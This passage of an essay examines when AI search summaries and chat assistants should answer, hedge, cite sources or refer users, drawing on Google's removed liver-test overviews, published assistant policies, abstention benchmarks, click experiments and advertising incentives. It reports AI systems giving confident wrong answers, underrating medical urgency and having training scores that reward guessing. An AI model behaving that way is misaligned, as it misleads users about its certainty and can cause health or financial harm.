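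### The liver-test summaries

In January 2026 the *Guardian* found that a Google search for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" returned an AI summary that listed many numbers with little context and didn't account for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Experts feared that people with serious liver disease would think they were healthy and skip further care. Google removed the summaries for that query and a similar one about "liver function tests", according to the Irish Examiner's *Google removes some AI summaries after users’ health put at risk*.

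The *Guardian* then tried "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range", where LFT stands for liver function test, and both still returned an AI Overview. These searches reword the original queries, so Google seems at first to have blocked particular wordings. Several hours after the story came out, TechCrunch found no summary for any of the variations, according to TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026). Google doesn't comment on individual removals, so it's unclear whether it had dealt with the whole subject by then or had only blocked the two additional queries the *Guardian* published.

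After Google removed AI Overviews from some medical searches, it still offered to answer the same questions in AI Mode, according to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation*. If a summary is too risky to show at the top of the results, Google needs a separate reason to offer a generated answer one click away. AI Mode can ask about the user's age and sex, which might justify offering an answer there, but only if it does ask.

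Two days after the story, the original searches returned short excerpts from ordinary results, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026). In effect, Google had stopped synthesizing an answer and was showing sources instead. This was only a partial improvement because a two-line excerpt can leave out the patient's age as easily as a summary can. Laboratories normally print their own reference range next to each result. An assistant could point the user to that range and suggest asking the doctor who ordered the test. It should also pass on the warning from Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust that people with serious liver disease can have normal results.

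Google told Gizmodo that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many of them the information "was not inaccurate" and was supported by high-quality websites. Even if the clinicians were right, a range that is accurate for one group of patients can mislead someone outside it, and readers couldn't tell from the summary whether the range applied to them. A quality check that tests only whether each number is true would miss this problem.

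Google left up other summaries, on cancer and mental health, that experts had called "completely wrong" and "really dangerous". Google said these summaries linked to well-known, reputable sources and told people when to seek expert advice. This is consistent with its published rules for high-stakes queries, but it shows a weakness in them. A link to a good page doesn't correct a bad summary of it, and many users won't click the link. The advice to see an expert helps only if people notice it. Gregory reported in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that Google plays down its warnings that the medical advice may be wrong.

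DRWF's *AI generated health summaries removed* reports that Hebditch welcomed the removals but warned that the same question, worded differently, might still bring up a misleading summary. Google's advice to ask several versions of a question makes this more likely. A safer system would group queries by meaning before deciding whether to answer, so that one decision covers every wording of a question.

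### Written rules for chat assistants

A chat assistant has no page of search results beneath its answer, so the user may be left with nothing if it answers badly or declines. Its developer therefore has to decide in advance what it should offer instead. OpenAI covers this in the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, which it first published in May 2024 and has revised several times. Anthropic covers it in the constitution for its Claude models, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training.

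In the 2025 editions of the Model Spec, OpenAI tells the assistant to express uncertainty whenever this would, or should, affect what the user does, and to take more care where a mistake could cause harm. The first edition also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

The ranking adds hedging to the choice between answering and abstaining. Suppose, as with the tenant's deposit, that a confident right answer is worth 1, a confident wrong one −4 and no answer 0. Suppose also that hedging lowers the value of a right answer to 0.8 but halves the harm of a wrong one, because some users will check it. The assistant should then answer plainly if it is more than 91% sure, hedge if it is between 71% and 91% sure, and otherwise abstain. Without the option to hedge, it should abstain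 whenever it is less than 80% sure.

The ranking has only one entry for "no answer", whatever the assistant offers instead. If the assistant can show the tenant the statute, which is worth 0.4, it should hedge only when its confidence is between 86% and 91%, and show the statute when its confidence is below 86%. At 75% confidence, an assistant that followed only the ranking would give the tenant a hedged answer, although the statute would serve them better.

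The Model Spec says factual claims should rest on reliable sources or explicit reasoning. The model's training data counts as a source, so an answer can meet this rule without links. For legal, medical and financial questions, the assistant should give people the information they need without giving definitive professional advice. It should briefly state its limits and suggest a professional where appropriate. If it doesn't do everything the user asked, it should say so rather than quietly do a worse job.

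Anthropic's constitution asks for much the same honesty about confidence. It also tells Claude to be sceptical of unreliable websites. It treats excessive caution as a real cost, so referring someone to a doctor isn't automatically the safe choice. It also distinguishes kinds of reliance. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can simply provide it. If they have said they want to improve, Claude should take that into account. This resembles the earlier distinction between one-off and repeated VAT calculations.

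The constitution's firmest rules on this choice are those that businesses building on Claude can't switch off. A business may confine Claude to its own products, for example, but Claude should still tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. An airline's assistant told not to discuss refunds would have to tell a customer that it can't, and the customer would know to call the airline. Claude should also direct people to emergency services or give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk.

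Neither company gives a numerical threshold or says when an assistant should put a document ahead of its own text. The chat documents deal mainly with how to answer honestly and when to decline. Google's rules are also vague, but they make comparison with ordinary results part of the decision.

It is hard to tell from existing tests how well the assistants follow these documents. Claude's high error rate on voting questions in autumn 2026 doesn't in itself breach the constitution, under which Claude should sound only as sure as it has reason to be. Claude gave wrong registration deadlines for Michigan, which would be a breach if it expressed no doubt about them. ChatGPT's failure to link reliably to official election sites broke a separate OpenAI promise, not the Model Spec, which contains no general duty to link. ChatGPT Health's tendency to recommend too little urgency in emergencies is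 a clearer failure, because the Model Spec requires the most care where a mistake could do the most harm.

The rule about telling users what an assistant can't help with protects them when the assistant won't discuss a subject, but not when it unintentionally gives a wrong answer. Air Canada's chatbot answered Jake Moffatt's question about bereavement fares incorrectly, so a duty to disclose refusals wouldn't have helped him.

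## How can one tell whether a policy serves users?

Air Canada could have caught its chatbot's mistake about bereavement fares before any customer did by asking it common questions and comparing the replies with the airline's policy page. Most tests of assistants work this way. A tester collects questions with known answers, puts them to the assistant and counts how many it answers correctly, answers incorrectly and declines to answer. These tests are inexpensive and easy to repeat, but they don't involve people who need the answers, so testers also have to study real users.

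### Measuring errors and coverage together

A system that can abstain can lower its error rate just by answering fewer questions, so its error rate means little without its coverage, the share of questions it answers. Low coverage also means little by itself, and *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) doesn't treat it as a failure without also reporting the risk.

A *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk, the error rate among the answers included, against coverage, the share of requests those answers represent. The tester sorts the system's answers by confidence score and adds them one at a time, starting with the most confident, calculating both values at each step. The assistant with 1,000 requests in the earlier example had a selective risk of 5.0% at 50% coverage, 10.6% at 80% and 18.5% at 100%. With a random confidence score, its curve would be a flat line at 18.5%.

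The *area under the curve* is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so a smaller area is better. This assistant's area is about 7.9%, compared with 18.5% for a random confidence score. Even a perfect score, which ranked every wrong answer last, would give 1.8%, because at high coverage the system has to include the questions it gets wrong. The area therefore depends on accuracy as well as ranking. A model that gets 7% of questions wrong has an area of 7% even if it ranks its answers at random, so it beats this assistant despite having a much worse confidence score.

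The area also averages over levels of coverage that no operator would choose, such as 5%. An operator that plans to answer 80% of requests should compare systems at 80%. Zhang and colleagues used this method, called comparison at matched coverage, to distinguish improvements in abstaining from improvements in answering. The operator can also fix the risk, say at 5%, and see which system answers more requests.

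Two models can sometimes be compared without a curve. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tests what models know about people, places and other entities. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described the entity correctly 38.80% of the time, but Llama abstained more often and gave a false description 30.00% of the time, against 58.67% for Gemma. Llama therefore did better on this test, as long as abstaining is better than being wrong. GPT-5-Mini declined 49.67% of the questions and gpt-oss-20B declined 55.93%. Whether so much caution is worthwhile depends on how many correct answers users lose and how much harm it prevents.

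### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Most well-known tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score. A model that is 20% sure of an answer scores 0.2 on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. On a multiple-choice test with four options, even a blind guess scores 0.25 on average.

Kalai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if a grader marks every reply as right or wrong and counts abstention as wrong, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its scoring guide suggests that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair reply containing false claims.

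This matters most when developers train models with the same kind of scoring. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where a reply gets no reward unless it contains the right number. The model therefore gets no reward for admitting that it can't solve a problem. Connecting it to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still be rewarded when the search fails.

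Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question. They use the scoring rule described earlier, which deducts t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, so answering improves the model's expected score only if it is more than t confident. Some human exams, including India's engineering entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT, have also deducted points for wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues give two reasons for stating the threshold. If a test hides its penalty, the best-scoring model may be one that readily guesses when the penalty is light, or one that rarely guesses when it is heavy, and developers can keep arguing about which penalty is right. If the test states the penalty, one model can do best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers. A tester can also ask the same questions at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 and see whether the model makes fewer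 errors as the threshold rises. Many models would probably do badly, since earlier tests found that they kept answering as the penalty went up.

The other proposal is to add these penalties to the tests that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench, where models repair software. Another specialised test of false answers would have little influence if all the prominent tests still rewarded guessing.

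This scoring would encourage models to abstain, but it still has only three outcomes: right, wrong and "I don't know". A reply that declines to state the deposit deadline and links to the statute would get 0, the same as a bare refusal. In the decision rule, this amounts to setting the value of sources (s) and of a hand-off (h) to zero. *KGHaluBench* recommends what it calls constructive abstention, where the model tells users how to find reliable information themselves, but it also puts all abstentions in one class.

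### What the abstention benchmarks found

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, tested 36 models on 6,000 questions about business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The models couldn't search the web, and the instructions told them that abstaining was better than giving a wrong answer. The score is

100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

so it ranges from −100 to 100. Abstentions and partly right answers add nothing. Since a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, a model gains by answering only if it is more than 50% sure.

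At the launch in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question, and so scored zero, would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus had the top score, 4.8, and answered 36% of the questions correctly. GPT-5, with a high reasoning setting, answered 39% correctly, but it gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest instead of abstaining or giving partly right ones. It was therefore wrong on about 49% of all the questions, which puts its score near −10.

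Jackson and colleagues chose questions that leading models found hard, and all of these models have successors, so the scores don't show how often a current assistant is wrong in ordinary use. They do show that knowing more answers is a different ability from recognizing when not to answer. An operator choosing by accuracy alone would have picked GPT-5 over Claude 4.1 Opus.

Many questions people ask have no definite answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions that included false premises, missing details, outdated information and matters nobody knows. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in mathematics and science, which such training focuses on.

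*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) suggests that the reasoning models it examined could internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but often failed to abstain from answering the unsolvable ones. If newer models do the same, a separate check on their internal activations could catch some unsolvable problems without improving the models' knowledge.

Neither benchmark includes requests that have a correct answer but where the user needs something other than an answer. A model could get full marks on both and still describe Pandora to a user who wants to play music.

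### How the cost of an error changes the ranking

To compare whole policies, a tester has to put a value on each outcome. In a test of 1,000 requests, for example, a right answer might be worth 1 and sources 0.4. Policy A answers 900 of the requests and gets 90 wrong, while Policy B answers 600 and gets 18 wrong. Both show sources for the rest.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 810 | 582 |
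| Wrong answers | 90 | 18 |
| Requests that get sources | 100 | 400 |
| Total value if an error does harm of 4 | 490 | 670 |
| Total value if an error does harm of 1 | 760 | 724 |

If an error does harm of 4, as with the tenant's deposit, A scores 810 − (90 × 4) + (100 × 0.4) = 490, and B scores 582 − (18 × 4) + (400 × 0.4) = 670. If it does harm of 1, as with the museum's hours, A scores 760 and B scores 724. The two score the same at a harm of 1.5, so B is the better policy above that level and A is better below it, even though neither system has changed.

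If A answers everything that B does, it also gives 300 extra answers, of which 228 (76%) are right. By the earlier threshold formula, an answer should be at least 70% likely to be right when an error does harm of 1, and at least 88% likely when it does harm of 4. This is why the extra answers are worth giving about museums but not about deposits.

An operator can use different policies for different requests. Suppose half of the requests are low-harm and half are high-harm, and each policy performs as well on one kind as on the other. Using A for every request scores 625, and using B for every request scores 697. Using A for the low-harm requests and B for the high-harm ones scores 715.

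The ranking on AA-Omniscience reverses in the same way when the penalty for wrong answers rises. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but it often abstained and was wrong on only about 22%, compared with about 31% for Claude 4.1 Opus. With the benchmark's penalty of 1 per wrong answer, Opus scores 4.8 and Haiku about −6. With a penalty of 4, Opus scores about −89 and Haiku about −71, both worse than the 0 a model would get by declining every question.

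The value of sources can also change the ranking. When an error does harm of 1, B ranks above A once sources are worth more than about 0.52. An operator can't learn from benchmark questions whether the true value is 0.4 or 0.6, because it depends on whether people open the sources, understand them and find what they need.

### When a search ends without a click

Clicks are the easiest thing to measure about users, but they don't show whether a search helped. According to UCLA Anderson Review, an analysis by the research firm SparkToro found that as many as 68% of Google searches in the United States in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click through to a website. A user who finds a museum's closing time on the results page has no reason to click, and a user who finds nothing useful also leaves without clicking.

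Researchers call the successful kind *good abandonment*. Li, Huffman and Tokuda studied it in their 2009 paper *Good abandonment in mobile and PC internet search*, long before search engines wrote their own answers.

In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish successful searches from failed ones at Microsoft. Trained judges watched recordings of complete search sessions and marked whether each search had succeeded. Of the 1,895 searches without a click, 53.2% had succeeded, and of the 5,009 with a click, 6.5% had failed. They deliberately included more of the difficult sessions, so these aren't the rates for ordinary searches, but the results show that a policy can't be judged by counting clicks.

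The researchers then trained a program to predict the judges' verdicts from users' behaviour. If a user spends some time at the top of the page, doesn't scroll far and doesn't rephrase the query, the search probably succeeded. Repeatedly rephrasing the query suggests that it failed. No single sign is enough, since a user may stay on a page a long time because it is useful or because it is confusing.

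For searches without a click, the program's balanced accuracy was 0.68. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to successes and failures, and guessing scores 0.5. Microsoft's previous rule scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. The program is accurate enough to compare large groups of users but not to tell whether any one person was satisfied.

The program has already changed how Microsoft interprets its experiments. One change to the ranking of results increased clicks, which would normally count as a success, but the program detected fewer good abandonments and no clear gain overall. Another change reduced clicks and increased good abandonments. In both cases, Microsoft investigated further instead of immediately launching or rejecting the change.

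This method has two problems when applied to response policies. The judges saw only what users did, so someone who read a wrong closing time, believed it and left would probably count as a success. The signals also depend on page layout. A long generated answer changes how far people scroll and how long they stay, whether or not it helps them. Hwang and colleagues don't use the measure when a change affects the data it needs.

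### What Pew's browsing data can show

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports that people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the overview on only about 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

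Google called this "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The comparison does have a weakness, because Google chooses which searches get an overview. It shows one more often for longer queries and those starting with a question word, many of which may need fewer clicks anyway. The gap remained after Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for these features and for differences between people, but they say the data can't establish a cause. They also collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the searches, so some pages may have gained or lost an overview in between.

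The higher rate of ended sessions could mean that more people found their answer or that more people gave up. To find out what effect the overviews have, researchers need to remove them for a randomly selected group of users.

### The Agarwal and Sen experiment

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience*, did this with a browser extension. They recruited US users of desktop Chrome through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. Of the 3,710 people who started the screening, 1,065 took part. The researchers also excluded 19 people who worked for Google rating search results.

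The extension assigned each participant at random to one of three groups for two weeks in January and February 2026:

- 396 people used Google as usual.
- 374 people used Google without AI Overviews. The extension removed each overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap.
- 295 people went to AI Mode whenever they searched.

Agarwal and Sen's April draft, *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, reports that over 95% of people in the first two groups either noticed no change or weren't sure. This makes it unlikely that knowing what the researchers were testing changed their behavior.

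Google produced an overview for about 41% of searches. The extension recorded when it did so, even if the extension then hid the overview, so the researchers could compare the same kind of search with the overview shown and hidden. The table gives the results from the paper's June revision, as PPC Land and Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* report them.

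| Searches for which Google produced an overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to websites per search, excluding ads | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches with no click to a website | 73% | 54% |
| Clicks followed by a return to the results | About 40% | About 40% |
| Visits that ended within ten seconds | About 18% | About 18% |

The overviews reduced clicks by 39.8% and increased zero-click searches by 34.5%. Since they appeared on 41% of searches, people made about ten fewer website visits per 100 searches overall. They didn't search more or less often, and ad clicks didn't change measurably.

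Several checks support the conclusion that the overviews caused the drop. On searches that had no overview to remove, the first two groups clicked about equally often. When the researchers changed the assignments after two weeks, people who started seeing overviews clicked less, and people who stopped seeing them clicked more. The effect also came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page, although Google, not the researchers, chose their positions.

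Hiding the overview on informational searches added 0.26 clicks per search, but the researchers found no clear effect on navigational or transactional searches. This is what one would expect if people mainly used overviews instead of reading a page. The estimates for navigational and transactional searches are less certain, though, because Google showed overviews on only 15% and 6% of them, compared with 53% of informational searches.

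At the end of the two weeks, participants rated their overall satisfaction with Google Search, the quality of its information and how easily they found things. The first two groups gave nearly identical ratings, about 4 out of 5. The researchers had already paid them and told them their answers wouldn't affect their pay.

If Google showed overviews only where they were better than the ordinary results, people who lost them for two weeks should have been somewhat less satisfied. Perhaps many overviews appear where they add little, but the survey may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit. According to the April draft, 713 people in these two groups stayed for the full two weeks, and just over 90% of them answered the survey. If ratings vary by about one point from person to person, a survey of that size can reliably detect a difference of about 0.2 points. Most searches had no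 overview, so to produce that difference, overviews might have had to raise satisfaction by half a point on the searches where they appeared.

### What Google says

Google gives a more favourable account of its AI Overviews. Liz Reid, its head of Search, said in 2025 that clicks from Search were stable in volume and had risen in quality (Radsch, 2026, *No Cure Without Evidence?*). She also says that the overviews mainly remove "bounce clicks", where a user opens a page and leaves almost immediately. Google has said that people who use the overviews are happier with their results. It has published no data that would let outsiders check these claims.

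A stable total doesn't contradict the experiment. Clicks from Google could stay the same from one year to the next if people searched more for other reasons, even though each overview reduced clicks. Agarwal and Sen measured what would have happened to the same searches without the overviews, which is the more useful comparison for a response policy.

The claim about bounce clicks fits the results poorly. Without overviews, people made 62 visits per 100 affected searches, and about 18% of those visits, or 11, ended within ten seconds. The overviews removed 25 visits per 100 searches, so even if all 11 very short visits were among them, the other 14 would have been longer. Very short visits also made up the same share of visits in both groups, about 18%.

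Whether a visitor stays ten seconds or returns to the results is a crude measure of a visit's quality. A person can spend five minutes on a page and learn nothing, or find a phone number in eight seconds. Google could have better evidence, such as whether people bought something after the click. But the visits that the overviews prevented looked just like the others on the measures Agarwal and Sen had.

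The experiment found no sign that users were happier, though it couldn't rule out a small improvement. Users may also be happy with a wrong answer. Someone who read on Google that Jake Paul had won a fight that had not yet taken place might have been fully satisfied. Agarwal and Sen's registration of the trial, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, lists clicks, scrolling, time and a survey of attitudes as outcomes, none of which measures whether people ended up with correct information.

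### When the assistant answers everything

The people whom the extension sent to AI Mode were much less satisfied than those who used Google as usual. They rated their overall satisfaction 1.14 points lower and the quality of information 1.15 points lower. They made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.53 among those who used Google as usual.

Many people left this group by removing the extension, and others installed another that restored plain web results. Those who stayed probably disliked AI Mode less than those who left, so the true drop in satisfaction may be larger than the measured one. For this reason, Agarwal and Sen treat these results as exploratory.

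A second experiment, by Stephanie Wang and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. Lazuk (2026) summarises the results in *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"*. Among the 1,100 people studied, removing Google's AI features raised the share of searches with a click to an outside website by 8.8 percentage points, while sending people only to AI Mode lowered it by 18.8 points. People in AI Mode trusted the information less, were less satisfied and felt less in control. Their use of other search engines rose by 11.2 points, and some complained of trouble reaching particular websites.

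Both experiments forced AI Mode on participants for all their searches, including those where they only wanted to open a familiar site. The experiments were therefore a fair test of a policy that answers nearly everything, and participants disliked that policy enough to look for ways around it. The results don't show that AI Mode is bad for people who choose it. Neither experiment tested whether participants would have been happy with AI Mode for long questions and ordinary links for the rest.

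### What a better trial would measure

The experiments compare whole products, but an operator has to decide how to respond to each request. A better trial would randomly assign individual requests to receive a synthesized answer, a quoted source or a hand-off. Operators would learn most from testing requests where the best response is unclear. A trial isn't needed to tell that a user who types "Pandora" wants the website, but for a question about parental leave, an answer and the official page might both be reasonable.

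The main outcome to measure should be what the user ends up knowing or doing. The day after someone asks about a deposit deadline, researchers could ask them what the deadline is, how sure they are and what they did about it, then check the answer against the law. For the museum, they could ask whether the visitor arrived while it was open. This measure would count a confident false belief as a failure even if the user was satisfied. It would also show how often people who got only a link found the right answer, which is what an operator most needs to know to estimate s.

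Satisfaction is still worth measuring, but right after each request, while people remember it. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) placed a short questionnaire under each AI overview in a search engine, asking users for a rating out of five and then the reason, and recorded their behaviour at the same time. A pop-up after every search would annoy users, so a large trial could show one after a random sample of searches.

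Someone should also check the answers themselves. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examines when overviews appear, how good their sources are, and whether their claims are faithful to those sources. Combined with the follow-up questions, this kind of check would show whether users noticed the errors. The earlier decision rule depends on whether they do, because an error that most users catch does less harm.

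Serious errors are rare, so the trial has to be large. If 3% of users end up with a false belief under one policy and 2% under another, researchers need about 3,800 requests with follow-ups per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need that many for each class of request they examine separately, such as medicine or law. One follow-up the next day isn't enough to measure learning. The trial could ask people to explain the subject or advise someone else, as in the experiments described earlier.

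Who takes part also matters. Agarwal and Sen's participants were paid volunteers on desktop computers, and people on phones may be less willing to open a long page. A company that runs a search service can avoid this problem by randomising its ordinary users. The Washington Post did so in October and November 2024, before it launched an AI search feature. According to *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), the newspaper assigned 37,561 readers by browser cookie to see either ordinary search results or the same results with an AI answer on top.

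The comparison in that trial could easily mislead, because the share of readers who got the AI answer changed from day to day and the period included a presidential election. If more of the readers who got the AI answer had entered in election week, their searches would have differed from other readers' even if the answer had no effect. The researchers therefore have to compare readers who entered on the same day. A trial that keeps the shares fixed avoids this problem.

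Researchers should keep comparing participants in the groups to which they were first assigned, including those who leave, because someone who switches off an assistant's answers after three days has given useful evidence about the policy. With AI Mode, the most informative result may be the number of people who found a way around it.

Some requests don't belong in such a trial. For example, researchers shouldn't randomly assign a person with a sudden, severe headache to receive a list of links. For emergencies, they can give volunteers invented cases, as Bean and colleagues did, and check whether the volunteers choose to call an ambulance.

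## How do commercial incentives bias the choice?

A careful trial can show which response serves users best, but the company that runs the assistant may earn more from a different one. Google's founders described this problem in search engines before Google was a company. In an advertising appendix to *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, their paper on the prototype they built at Stanford, Brin and Page (1998) reported that a major search engine did not return a large airline's homepage when someone searched for the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive ad tied to that search. A better search engine would have made the ad unnecessary and might have lost the revenue from it.

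Someone who types an airline's name into a search engine usually wants the airline's website, so the search engine should link to it without charging the airline. Brin and Page concluded that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". They worried most about small biases. For example, a search engine could slightly raise the scores of friendly companies, which outsiders would find very hard to detect.

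Ordinary incompetence, rather than the ad, may explain why the airline's homepage was missing. The same paper reports that most commercial search engines returned nothing from whitehouse.gov for "bill clinton", an omission that benefited no advertiser. But a company that earns money from a fault has less reason to fix it.

### When a detour pays

Economists use the term *search diversion* for an intermediary making people search more than they would like. Hagiu and Jullien (2011), in *Why do intermediaries divert search?*, give two motives for it. The intermediary may earn enough extra from each visitor to make up for the visitors it drives away, and it may be able to influence sellers' decisions, such as pricing.

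Hagiu and Jullien's model, which also appears in an earlier draft, has two shops, and each consumer strongly prefers one of them. The intermediary knows better than the consumer which one. It earns money from every visit to a shop, and it chooses how often to send people to the right shop first. It always wants each visit to be easy, but it may want consumers to visit the other shop too. Supermarkets similarly put milk at the back so that shoppers pass other products on the way.

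Suppose 100 people use a recommendation service that earns $1 for each shop visit. If it always recommends the right shop first and people stop there, it earns $100. If it sends half of them to the wrong shop first, people make 1.5 visits on average, so the service earns more than $100 as long as fewer than a third of its users give up on it.

Charging users for access weakens the incentive to divert them. Suppose each person also pays the service a fee of 1. The service now earns 200 by recommending the right shop every time, and diversion is more profitable only if fewer than a fifth of users leave, because the service loses the fee from each user who does. Hagiu and Jullien (2013) prove the general version of this result in *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation and Platform Competition*.

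Competition does not guarantee good service. In the same paper, competing platforms divert at least as much as a monopolist does, and they divert more when they compete for advertisers than when they compete for users. Diversion falls as the competing platforms become more alike, so competition may restrain an assistant if users see its rivals as close substitutes.

An assistant can divert a user by putting its own summary, surrounded by ads, ahead of the page the user needed. But unlike a referral to the wrong shop, a summary may be exactly what the user wanted. Whether it diverts the user depends on how valuable the answer and the page each are to that user, and the decision rule can take both values into account.

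### Adding revenue to the decision rule

The earlier rule counts only what a response is worth to the user. Now let r be what the operator gains by answering and keeping the user on its own page, measured on the same scale. (It no longer stands for the chance of reaching an adviser.) An operator that includes this gain answers when:

pb − (1 − p)c + r > max(s, h)

The threshold becomes:

p > (max(s, h) + c − r) / (b + c)

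Revenue therefore lowers the threshold by r/(b + c). This is an illustration, and the values below don't measure any company's conduct.

When r is 0.2, the confidence needed to answer a question about the museum's hours, where an error does harm of 1, falls from 0.70 to 0.60. For the tenant's deposit, where an error does harm of 4, it falls only from 0.88 to 0.84. At 65% confidence, telling the visitor a closing time is worth 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30 to them, less than the 0.4 they would get from the museum's page. The operator adds r, values the answer at 0.50, and gives it anyway.

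The bias is therefore largest where errors seem to do little harm. No single user loses more than 0.2 on average in either case, but the range of confidence in which the operator makes the wrong choice is two and a half times as wide for the museum. The operator can also underestimate the harm of an error. If it treats the tenant's question like one about opening hours, with c at 1, it will answer at 60% confidence, although answering serves the tenant only at 88% or more.

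It takes more revenue to change the decision in clear cases. For the user who types "Pandora" to hear music, revenue r would have to reach 0.8 before an answer could replace the link, even if the answer were certain. Revenue of 0.2 changes only borderline decisions, and those are also the ones outsiders would find hardest to call wrong.

Revenue (r) can affect the choice even if a system's designers never discuss it or enter it into a formula. A system that learns its policy partly from whether people stay and engage may come to favour responses that hold attention. Google's system learns this way when it drops AI Overviews that people ignore.

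### Pressures from different kinds of business

The direction of the bias depends on how the operator earns money and what it pays for. The table shows the threshold for answering under four assumptions, each with the source worth 0.4 to the user.

| What the operator takes into account | Museum hours | Tenant's deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user's interest | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Also a gain of 0.2 if the user stays | 0.60 | 0.84 |
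| Also a payment of 0.2 if it sends the user to the source | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Also a cost to itself of 1 for each wrong answer | 0.80 | 0.90 |

When advertisers pay by the view, the company behind an assistant has a reason to keep the user talking, since a longer conversation has room for more ads. Payment by the click rewards the company for sending the user away, but only to the advertiser. OpenAI sells ChatGPT ads both ways, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), so a single product can create both incentives.

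Sales fees also affect where an assistant sends a user who needs a person. Suppose the free advice line is worth 0.7 to the tenant, and a claims company that keeps part of the deposit is worth 0.4. If the company pays the operator a fee worth 0.4, the operator values that referral at 0.8 and prefers it. The tenant did need a person, so a test that checks only whether the assistant handed the user on would miss the problem. A firm can also oversell its own goods. Peitz and Sobolev (2025), in *Inflated Recommendations*, work out when a monopolist's personalised recommendations reduce overall welfare.

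Liability pushes operators towards referral, sometimes rightly. An operator that gives the tenant's losses only half their weight would answer at 80% confidence. Adding a liability of 2 for each wrong answer raises its threshold back to the correct 88%. But an operator rarely loses anything from an unhelpful referral, so heavy liability can make it send people to a doctor or lawyer with questions its assistant could have answered well.

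Operators have a reason to avoid searches because computing costs money. In the earlier example, searching added 0.25 to the value of the answer about the deposit and the wait took away 0.15, leaving the tenant 0.10 better off. If the search costs the operator more than 0.10 on the same scale, the operator saves money by having the model answer from memory.

Subscriptions reward a company for making its assistant worth paying for, but they interact with advertising when the company sells both. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a single company that chooses the quality, price and amount of advertising for each of its plans. In the model, advertising can fund useful service for people who would otherwise get none. But the company also makes its middle plans worse than it would without ads. Premium customers then have a poorer alternative, so the company can charge them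 more for the same ad-free service.

In some versions of the model, users as a group do best under a moderate limit on advertising. With no limit, ads spoil too much of the service, and a complete ban removes money that would have paid for better answers. Ji and colleagues assume that better answers make ads more valuable and that ads make answers less useful, so the result shows only that a ban could backfire. Their measure of quality covers the AI model's capability and the number of messages a user gets, but not whether the user should have received an answer at all.

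### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would test ads at the bottom of ChatGPT's answers for US users of the free version and the $8-a-month Go plan. The ads appeared in February. Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026) cites the enormous cost of running the models. Two days before OpenAI's announcement, Google had said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, though it already showed them in AI Overviews. Anthropic promises that Claude will stay free of ads and that advertisers won't influence its responses.

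OpenAI states that it labels ads, separates them visually from the response and doesn't let them influence answers. It matches them to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and earlier interactions with ads. Advertisers see only totals, such as views or clicks. Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, thought the first ads looked harmless but noticed that OpenAI had left itself free to introduce other kinds of ads and ways of selling them later.

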